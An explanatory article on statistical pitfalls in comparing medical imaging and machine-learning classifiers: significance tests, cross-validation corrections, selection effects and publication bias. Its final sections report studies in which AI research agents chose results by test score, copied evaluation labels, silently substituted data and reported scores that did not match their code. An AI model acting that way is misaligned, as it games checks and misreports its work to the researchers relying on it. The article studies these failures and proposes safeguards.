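In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) estimated how many published claims rest on leads like this. They examined the 126 classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical image analysis conference. More than 80% claimed that one method outperformed the others. Only 65% used a test set, and 13% tested the differences for statistical significance. The median lead over the second-best method was one percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

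They calculated the chance that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner, given the reported scores. The chance can't exceed 50%, its value when the two scores tie. They could calculate it for only 43 papers, because the others did not report accuracy for two methods on a separate test set of known size. It was above 5% in 37 of the 43 papers (86%) and above 30% in 25 (58%).

Segmentation papers did somewhat better. The chance was above 5% in 53% of the 131 papers that could be analysed, even though the median test set had only 62 images. A Dice score summarizes many pixels, so each image provides more information than a single right or wrong answer.

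The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) offers the calculation as an online tool, *Claims Reloaded*. The tool's *Publication and Citation* page still refers readers to the May 2025 preprint, and there seems to be no journal version yet.

### The formula behind the 86%

Two methods, A and B, are scored on the same n images. Let x₁ be the number that only A gets right and x₂ the number that only B gets right. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect which is ahead. If a and b are the two accuracies and c is the share of images that both get right, then

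x₁ = n(a − c) and x₂ = n(b − c)

Let p₁ and p₂ be the corresponding shares among all future images, so that A is truly better if p₁ is larger than p₂. Christodoulou and colleagues start by treating every possible set of shares as equally likely. Given the test results, the shares then follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to 1:

(p₁, p₂, 1 − p₁ − p₂) ~ Dirichlet(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, n − x₁ − x₂ + 2)

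They drew many random values from this distribution and counted how often p₁ was no larger than p₂. Under this distribution, p₁/(p₁ + p₂) follows a beta distribution, so the chance that p₁ is no larger than p₂ equals the chance of getting at least x₁ + 1 heads in x₁ + x₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose the accuracies are 86% and 85% on 500 images, and both methods are right on 80%. Then only the winner is right on x₁ = 30 images, and only the runner-up on x₂ = 25. The chance that the runner-up is at least as good is the chance of at least 31 heads in 56 tosses of a fair coin, about 25%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, x₁ is 240, x₂ is 200, and the chance falls to about 3%. Christodoulou and colleagues likewise found that confirming a one-point lead takes at least eight times the median test set of 500 images.

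The result depends heavily on c, which papers rarely report.

| Images that both methods get right | Chance with 500 images | Chance with 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 34% | 12% |
| 80% | 25% | 3% |
| 83% | 16% | 0.2% |

Christodoulou and colleagues assumed that c, the share of images that both methods classify correctly, was 67%, the median for five networks they ran on 12 medical tasks. Where the reported accuracies made this impossible, they used the nearest possible value. For example, methods with accuracies of 86% and 85% must both be right on at least 71% of the images, so c would be set to 71%. But c is that low only if the two methods never misclassify the same image. Real classifiers share many mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found on ImageNet, so this assumption makes the leads of accurate methods look less reliable than they are.

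They also tried 47% and 83%, the quartiles from their 12 tasks, and reached the same conclusion. But for methods that average more than 91.5% accuracy, even 83% is too low to be possible, so all three assumptions lead to the same value. With accuracies of 96% and 95% on 500 images, that value gives a 23% chance that the runner-up is as good. If the runner-up also made 15 of the winner's 20 mistakes, the chance would be 11%. The figures of 86% and especially 58% may therefore be too high, but a one-point lead on 500 images would usually still be weak evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by uploading their results for each case to the online tool.

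### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't correct for picking the winner from many candidates on the same data. Suppose researchers test twenty equally good versions of their own network and compare only the best one with a rival that is just as good. In the earlier notation, the best version leads by 1.87σ√(1 − ρ) on average, and the standard error of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The average lead is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, whatever the size of the test set. For that lead, the formula gives a chance of about 9% that the rival is as good, and with 1,000 versions it would give about 1%, even though the rival is just as good in both cases.

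Comparing first and second place among the twenty is less misleading, because the runner-up was lucky too. On average, it trails the winner by only about 0.3 standard errors, which gives a chance of about 37% that the winner isn't really better. Christodoulou and colleagues compared the top two methods in each paper, but a results table usually omits the versions that the researchers tried and dropped. Some of the 43 papers also had only a training set and a "validation" set, which the audit counted as a test set, so the researchers may have tested on images they had already used to make choices.

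Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often a selected winner is no better than the model it replaces. In experiments on five collections of datasets, the simplest rule tested replaced the current model whenever the best of several candidates beat it on validation data. Sunaryono then scored both models on data set aside from the start. Depending on the collection, 12.5% to 25.6% of the replacements were no better. The share was 38% to 64% among replacements with a validation gain of 0.5 points or less, and at most 4% among those with a gain above 2 points. These thresholds apply to validation sets of about the size used there, often 1,800 cases, and would be higher with 200.

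### Testing two classifiers on one test set

A significance test gives a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two classifiers were equally good. By convention, researchers call the difference significant if p is below 0.05.

McNemar's test is the usual choice for two classifiers scored on the same cases. Like the formula above, it uses only the cases that exactly one of them gets right. If the classifiers are equally good, each of these cases is as likely to favour one as the other. In the example with 500 images, the split is 30 to 25, and 55 tosses of a fair coin would be at least this uneven about 59% of the time. With 4,000 images, the split is 240 to 200 and p is about 0.06, just short of significance. The formula gave 3% for the same data, about half as much, mainly because McNemar's test counts large leads in either direction.

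Small test sets provide few cases that can distinguish two classifiers. If two networks in the invented paper disagree on 12 of the 200 scans, one of them must be right on at least 10 of the 12 for p to fall below 0.05. That is a lead of eight scans, or four percentage points.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is no substitute for a paired test. On 4,000 images, the 95% interval is about 84.9% to 87.1% for an accuracy of 86%, and about 83.9% to 86.1% for an accuracy of 85%. These intervals overlap widely, although the evidence for a difference is fairly strong. Each interval includes chance variation in how hard the test images are. Both classifiers are tested on the same images, so this shared variation cancels out when researchers compare them image by image.

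McNemar's test assumes independent cases, so it is unsuitable when each patient contributes several scans. Researchers can instead resample whole patients and recalculate the difference each time. The test's result also applies only to the two trained models. Training with another seed or different patients might produce a different winner, even if the two designs are equally good. Sunaryono also points out that standard tests for a pair of classifiers assume the researchers chose the pair before seeing the results.

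### Why cross-validation needs a different test

Ten-fold cross-validation gives ten differences in accuracy between two classifiers. Researchers often use these in a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√10, where s is the standard deviation of the ten differences. This standard error is correct only if the differences are independent. They are not, because the training sets overlap and each test fold is also used to train the classifiers tested on the other nine.

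Suppose there are J differences, each with true variance v, and any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is v(1 − r)/J + vr. The observed s² is too small, because its expected value is only v(1 − r). Expressed in terms of s², the variance of the average is therefore

s² · (1/J + r/(1 − r))

One run of ten-fold cross-validation isn't enough to estimate r, the correlation between the fold differences. The ten differences give only a mean and a spread, and the spread depends on both r and the variance v of each difference. In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio proposed setting r to the share of the data in each test fold. For ten folds, r is 1/10 and r/(1 − r) is 1/9, so the corrected standard error is s√(1/10 + 1/9), where s is the standard deviation of the ten differences.

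If the average difference is 1.2 points and s is 1.5, the ordinary standard error is 0.47 points and p is about 0.03. The corrected standard error is 0.69 points, and p rises to about 0.12. The correction matters more when researchers repeat the cross-validation with new folds. Thirty repeats give 300 differences, and the ordinary standard error shrinks to s/√300 even though there are no new patients. The corrected standard error can never fall below s/3.

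In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the ordinary t-test finds a false difference between classifiers. They took samples from four datasets, made two copies of each sample, and shuffled the same share of the labels at random in each copy. The same algorithm should on average do equally well on both copies, so a valid test should find a significant difference no more than 5% of the time. Across 420 scenarios, the t-test found one about 19% of the time with a single run of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time with 30 repeats.

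Zeng and colleagues also reviewed studies published in high-impact journals between 2020 and 2025. Of 210 studies that clearly described a test based on cross-validation folds, 204 (97%) used one that assumes the fold results are independent. Only four used the Nadeau and Bengio correction. They stress that an invalid test does not make a finding false, since a large difference may still be significant under a valid one. The 97% covers only studies that clearly described their test. Of 1,875 studies that compared models, 54% did not clearly report any test or confidence interval for the comparison.

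The correction helps, but its assumed value of r can be wrong. The false positive rate was still significantly above 5% in 44% of the scenarios with ten folds and in 19% with five. In a second set of simulations with a different design, the correction controlled the false positive rate.

Zeng and colleagues therefore propose their own test, SHARP, which estimates r from the data. It splits the patients at random into two halves, cross-validates both classifiers separately within each half, and repeats this with new splits. The halves share no patients, so the gap between their results shows the true variance, and comparing different splits shows the correlation. SHARP kept false positives under control in nearly all the scenarios. It detected real differences 27.8 percentage points more often than an older valid test, which repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. However, SHARP trains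 every classifier on less than half the patients, and the best classifier for a small training set may not be the best for a larger one. Zeng and colleagues consider the Nadeau and Bengio correction a reasonable alternative when data are scarce.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The same dependence affects confidence intervals for a single classifier's score. Roth tested this by setting aside half the rows of each dataset and running five-fold cross-validation on the rest. The usual 95% interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated as if the folds were independent. Across about 1,800 datasets and three algorithms, this interval contained the AUC on the held-out half only 55% of the time.

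Part of this shortfall comes from the design of the experiment. The held-out AUC is itself an estimate and should be about as noisy as the cross-validated one, so even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would contain the held-out AUC only about 83% of the time. Five folds also give a poor estimate of the spread. Even if the folds were independent, the usual interval would contain the held-out AUC only about 76% of the time. Dependence between folds probably explains much of the gap between 76% and 55%.

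Replacing 1.96 with the larger value appropriate for five folds raised Roth's figure to 70%, and the Nadeau and Bengio correction raised it to about 76%. The widest interval, which uses the standard deviation of the folds without dividing it by √5, reached about 87%. Roth recommends this interval but notes that it falls short of 95%. It may be wide enough when measured against 83%. According to *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, a large comparison of methods, there is no general agreement on which interval to use.

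### Correcting for many candidates

Twenty networks form 190 pairs. If researchers pick the winner from the test scores and then test its lead over the runner-up, they have in effect searched all 190 pairs for a large difference. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for p by the number of comparisons, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.00026. If two networks in the invented paper disagreed on 12 scans and the winner was right on all 12, p would be 0.0005, which is still above the threshold.

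Choosing the winner on validation data reduces the number of comparisons to 19 and raises the threshold to 0.0026, so the same result would be significant. A single comparison with a baseline named in advance needs no correction. For example, the data-analysis program *4Cast Lab* (2026) selects a model by cross-validation on the training data and compares it with one such baseline on the test set. It applies the Bonferroni correction only when it also compares the selected model with the other candidates.

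Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when classifiers make similar mistakes. Westphal and Brannath, in *Evaluation of multiple prediction models*, propose using this similarity to choose among several promising models on the test set, with a correction for their number. One way to shortlist them is to take every model whose validation score is within one standard error of the best. According to *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019), this made studies more likely to confirm a good model and led to better final models on average.

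This departs from the rule that the test set should score only one chosen model. The winner's raw test score is again too high, so the researchers need to report something that allows for the selection. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, provide a lower limit for the winner's true performance:

1. Use cross-validation on the training data to pick a group of promising models, and retrain them.
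2. Score them all on the test set, and pick the winner.
3. Draw test cases at random with replacement, thousands of times, and rescore every model on each draw.
4. In each draw, convert each model's score to a percentile of its own scores over all the draws, and record the highest percentile. These records show how often at least one model in the group gets lucky.
5. Use them to set a stricter probability threshold than the usual 5%.
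6. Give less weight to the test cases that the winner got right, until it would match its observed score only as often as this threshold allows. Its accuracy under the new weights is the lower limit.

The procedure requires no training after step 1. In simulations with 50 to 150 test cases, the limits were below the true performance about as often as they should be, or slightly more often. Choosing among several models also gave a slightly better winner, but this advantage shrank as samples grew. All the candidates in these simulations were versions of one simple method, so the gain might differ for a mix of classifiers.

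Rink and Brannath also applied the procedure to breast tissue samples, using 523 for training and 175 for testing. The winner's test accuracy was 96.0% regardless of how many models competed. The table compares their lower limits with those from the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni but also doesn't account for similarity between models.

| Models compared on the test set | Lower limit, Rink and Brannath | Lower limit, Šidák correction |
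|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% (no correction needed) | 92.9% (no correction needed) |
| 6 | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 92.0% | 90.7% |

Correcting for the comparison of six models therefore lowered the guaranteed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Such corrections can also account for the choice of threshold for a positive diagnosis. *Statistical inference for diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple comparisons* describes an evaluation of five cancer models at five thresholds each, with all 25 combinations tested on the same 190 patients.

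A lower limit of this kind can show that the winner is at least 92% accurate, which may be all a hospital needs to know. Unlike McNemar's test, it doesn't test whether the winner is better than the runner-up, whose limit may be almost the same.

### What one dataset cannot show

Like the protocols for an honest score, these tests apply only to patients from the same source as the data. More scans from one hospital would make a p-value smaller but would not show whether the winning classifier would also do best at another hospital or on another disease.

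To claim that one method is generally better, researchers need several datasets, each counted as one observation. Zeng and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar proposed for this purpose in 2006. It ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same method. The test is valid for datasets that are truly separate, but not for the folds of one dataset. SARTAJ and the Nickparvar collection share many images, so treating them as two observations would count those images twice.

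With five datasets, the Wilcoxon test can never reach significance at the usual 5% level. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on all five datasets by chance in 2 of 32 cases, or 6%. With six datasets, that probability falls to 3%. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for more than five datasets, and warn that it often misses real differences with fewer than ten. With two to five, they suggest running a valid test within each dataset and checking whether the results agree.

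## How can inflated results be spotted and prevented?

Readers can often find signs of an inflated score from the published paper alone, but few of these signs are proof. Suppose the researchers in the invented paper report 800 training scans and 200 test scans in their methods section, and say only that they used each network's "best epoch". The table shows how six common warning signs apply to this paper.

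| Warning sign | In the invented paper | What it shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validation set named | Yes | The researchers chose on test data, or on training data without mentioning it | The code that splits the data |
| "Best epoch", with no mention of which data | Yes | Someone compared epochs, probably on the test set | The code that saves the network |
| One seed | Yes | Another seed might change the ranking | Repeat runs, and the authors' word on how many seeds they tried |
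| More images than patients | No | Patients may appear on both sides of the split | Patient identifiers |
| Baseline scores copied from other papers | No, but the settings came from other papers | Methods may have had different data or budgets | Retraining the baselines |
| Lead smaller than its standard error | Depends on the runner-up | The test set cannot separate the two networks | Both networks' results for each scan |

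A paper's text can prove leakage only through an explicit admission. The rescue-drone study reports keeping the weights with the highest test accuracy, which establishes selection leakage even without access to the code.

Readers can check very small leads themselves, even when a paper omits the case-by-case results. Suppose the winner is right on 180 of the 200 scans and the runner-up on 178. The evidence for the winner is strongest if the two networks disagree on only two scans, and even then McNemar's test gives p = 2 × (1/2)², or 0.5. For a lead of L cases, the smallest possible p is 2 × (1/2)^L, which is below 0.05 only if L is at least six. A lead on 200 scans must therefore be at least three percentage points to be significant.

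Code can show which scores determined when to save a network. It usually can't show which runs the researchers deleted, or which settings they changed after seeing a test result. To learn about those, readers depend on the researchers' own account or on complete logs.

### Checklists and preregistration

Several checklists have items for the missing details, including how authors split the data and chose the final model. REFORMS covers science based on machine learning, TRIPOD+AI covers clinical prediction models, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging. The COVID-19 papers that Roberts and colleagues excluded for poor documentation had each failed at least one CLAIM item. These exclusions show that authors often leave out such details, but they aren't evidence that requiring a checklist would improve how authors handle test data. Researchers who see nothing wrong with choosing an epoch by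 its test score could fill in a checklist honestly and still publish an inflated result.

Preregistration means publishing a plan before seeing the results. For a comparison of classifiers, the plan would list the candidates, their tuning budgets, the data split and the rule for naming a winner. There is little direct evidence of how much preregistration reduces inflation in such comparisons. A plan is also hard to enforce with public datasets, because anyone can download the test labels before writing it.

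### Competitions with hidden labels

Competition organizers can enforce the separation by withholding the final test labels. Public and private scores on Kaggle agree closely, which suggests that this works well when test sets are large. But the winner's private score is still the best of many, and chance can decide the top places when the private set is small. Teams also differ in skill and computing power, so a competition is better at finding a good entry than at showing which method is best.

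### Neutral comparison studies

*A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2018), a letter first posted in 2012, describes hundreds of papers that proposed new ways to classify patients by gene activity. Almost all reported that the new method beat existing ones, which suggested to Boulesteix and Eugster that something was wrong with the comparisons.

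Developers can inflate their own method's results by refining it on the same datasets they later use to show its superiority, choosing datasets or settings that suit it, or leaving out the strongest rivals. They also tend to accept a rival's poor result when a programming problem caused it, whereas they would keep looking for the error if their own method had done badly.

Boulesteix and Eugster therefore call for neutral comparison studies, which meet three conditions:

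- The main aim is the comparison itself, not the introduction of a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier is less neutral than someone who has often used several of them.
- The authors choose the methods, datasets and measures of success in a rational way.

The nnU-Net comparison meets the first condition but does less well on the second, because its authors had developed nnU-Net. Boulesteix and Eugster warn that readers can't reliably get a neutral comparison from an ordinary paper by ignoring the new method and looking only at its rivals, because authors usually give the rivals too little attention.

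Neutral studies could also report failures. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams that have the same idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by luck, and the tenth gets one by adjusting the method to fit its data, so readers see only two successes. A large comparison study would get the other eight results published.

The main evidence for neutral comparison studies is that careful comparisons have overturned published claims. In metric learning, for example, most methods performed about equally under the same conditions. But a neutral comparison can still be unfair. Boulesteix and Eugster suggest setting hyperparameters by "standard practice rules", but the usual defaults turned out to be poor choices for small image datasets. They also consider the 10 to 15 datasets used in many comparisons too few, because a method's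 relative performance varies so much between datasets.

### Estimating bias across a field

Unpublished failures leave no trace in any single paper, but they can distort the pattern across many. Accuracy should rise or hold steady as datasets grow, yet in published studies of brain disorders it tends to fall. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, use this pattern to estimate how well classifiers in a field really perform. They model the accuracy that a team gets with n cases as

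y = A + αn^β + w

A is the accuracy classifiers would approach with unlimited data. Since α and β are both negative, A + αn^β rises towards A as the sample size n grows. The noise w has a standard deviation of c/√n and a mean of ζ/√n, where ζ measures overfitting to reused test data. Teams publish only if the observed accuracy y is above a threshold.

In one simulation, with A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.5, true accuracy rises from 72% with 50 cases to 77% with 1,000. If teams publish only results above 80%, average published accuracy falls from 85% to 81% over the same range. Small studies have noisier scores and more overfitting, so their published results overstate true accuracy by more.

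Saidi and colleagues estimate A from real studies by finding the values that best reproduce the average and spread of published accuracies at each sample size. They use the lowest accuracies published at similar sample sizes as the threshold. The table compares their estimates of A for classifiers of brain scans with the accuracies reported in large individual studies.

| Condition | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Cases in that study |
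|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

Two of the three large studies fall within the intervals. For autism, Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's classifier could be improved, but their estimate may also be too high. The model assumes that inflation shrinks quickly as datasets grow, but Yagis and colleagues found that splitting brain scans by slice still inflated accuracy greatly with 200 people. The model also treats falling accuracy as a sign of bias, although larger studies may simply include patients who are harder to diagnose. The method is therefore more useful for warning that a field's results may be inflated than for correcting the results of any one paper.

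### Automated checks

Software can search for leakage in far more studies than human reviewers could, but the program Yang and colleagues wrote to trace data through code missed many of the selection leakage cases they found by hand. Such a program also needs the study's code, and it can't detect a decision a researcher makes between runs.

Language models can review a paper for signs of leakage. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, from April 2026, Domonkos Varga gave six models the rescue-drone paper, which reported 99% accuracy on gestures performed by six people. All six models concluded that the same people were probably in both the training and test data. The paper also states outright that the weights with the highest test accuracy were kept, but only one model, GLM-5, objected to this. Varga's own analysis also focused on the overlap in people.

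This test shows little about how reliable such reviews are. It used one flawed paper, and the prompt asked specifically about data leakage. It included no sound paper for comparison, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The models also made factual slips, and three of them gave three different counts of the examples.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured false alarms. They asked a language model to look for four kinds of fault in research projects carried out by AI systems. They used 200 examples for each kind, half of them faulty, and added some of the faults by hand. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given logs and code.

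| Fault | Material | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing results by test score | Paper only | 32% | 25% |
| Choosing results by test score | Paper, logs and code | 67% | 27% |
| Data leakage | Paper only | 47% | 56% |
| Data leakage | Paper, logs and code | 83% | 22% |

Even with logs and code, most of the model's warnings could be wrong if the fault is uncommon. For example, if one project in five chose its results by test score, about 38% of the warnings for that fault would be correct. The model can still help human reviewers decide where to look. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research.

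*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a similar problem for scientific code in general. In one test, an automated auditor caught 73% of faulty programs but also flagged 36% of correct ones. The model that had written the programs caught only about 26% of the faulty ones. Some of the programs counted as faulty may be correct, because the benchmark used to judge them contains errors.

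### AI agents that choose results by test score

An AI research agent is a language model that writes and runs code, then uses the results to choose what to try next. It can test far more candidates than a person can, so it is more likely to find one that scores well by chance.

Luo and colleagues tested whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use test scores to choose among experiments. For each of 20 projects, they took five experiments whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then reversed only the test scores, so a system that ignored them would have kept making the same choices.

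| System | Test scores | Chose the experiment with the best validation score | Chose the one with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

Luo and colleagues found no case of either system training on test data. However, both sometimes replaced the data they were given with a subset or with made-up data, and did not always disclose this in the finished paper.

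Agents can also report the wrong score. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers that five AI systems had written about computer engineering problems. Of 12 papers by The AI Scientist v2 whose scores could be checked, seven failed. In four of these, the score came from a different run than the submitted code. One paper reported 25.39 when its code scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a score that was too low, so carelessness may be partly to blame. Meng and colleagues also built one of the five systems, which passed all 12 of its checks.

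Agents that can read the evaluation labels may copy them. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave two agents 600 training cases and 200 labelled evaluation cases, and repeatedly asked them to raise the evaluation score. The score reached 100% in all ten runs, while accuracy on 200 hidden cases averaged about 81%. In a larger experiment with 13 agents and 34 tasks, agents exploited the evaluation labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying them or training on them. More capable agents exploited the labels more often.

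Even without access to the labels, an agent can overfit a small validation set. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent tried to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. It developed 34 methods, using their errors on six models as a guide. The validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Bertran and colleagues found much less overfitting with validation sets of at least 5,000 cases. On five classification tasks, their agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, and validation accuracy stayed within 1.9 points of accuracy on separate data. The agents did at least as well with this limited feedback as with full scores.

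The same problem affects significance tests. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four recent agents for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no real effects. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of the reported findings were significant, compared with 5% for a valid test chosen in advance. The best of 15 independent tests would be significant 54% of the time, and the best of about 76 would be significant 98% of the time.

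*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two AI agents that were told to favour analyses supporting a hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent changed its written verdicts. In one run, it relied on a looser rule after its main test was not significant. Reviewers therefore need to check an agent's results and compare its conclusions with them.

### Safeguards for agents

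In a smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues, telling agents not to exploit the evaluation labels reduced the share of runs that did so from 100% to 8.3%. Hiding the labels is safer because it does not depend on agents following instructions.

Separating scoring from model building can also lead to better models. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Kaggle competitions and fixed the data split in advance. A separate program scored each candidate on hidden labels, and a second hidden set was used to choose the final model. After 72 hours, the agent ranked ahead of 76% of human entrants on average, compared with 56% when agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. Using the second hidden set for the final choice made little difference, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute most of the earlier problem to noisy and inconsistent scoring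 rather than memorized data.

Automatic checks can help agents correct their work. *LeakBench* (2026) had agents build models of clinical risk and used a program to check whether the models relied on information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made. No leaks were observed in the models of agents that received the results and could make revisions. The leaks had barely changed the AUC, so they could not have been detected from the scores alone.

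Unlike people, agents can also repeat their work without remembering the first attempt. Bertran and colleagues tested for overfitting by having fresh agents try to reproduce results from short summaries. This test caught all 38 cases of serious overfitting and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 cases.

Gunsilius and colleagues correct p-values by rerunning the agent on random subsamples of the data and recording how often it chooses the same analysis. They define λ as how often it does so when the analysis gives a p-value no larger than the original, divided by how often it does so overall. If there is no real effect, a valid analysis chosen in advance gives a p-value of at most p with probability p. By Bayes' rule, that probability becomes λp once the agent has chosen the analysis, so the corrected p-value is λp. For example, if p is 0.02 and the agent is three times more likely to choose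 the analysis when its p-value is 0.02 or less than it is overall, the corrected value is 0.06.

In simulations, the correction reduced false positives to about 5%. It requires many extra runs and an agent that behaves consistently, and it assumes that the researcher wrote the instructions without looking at the data. If a researcher reads the first result and then changes the prompt, rerunning the agent can't correct for that choice.
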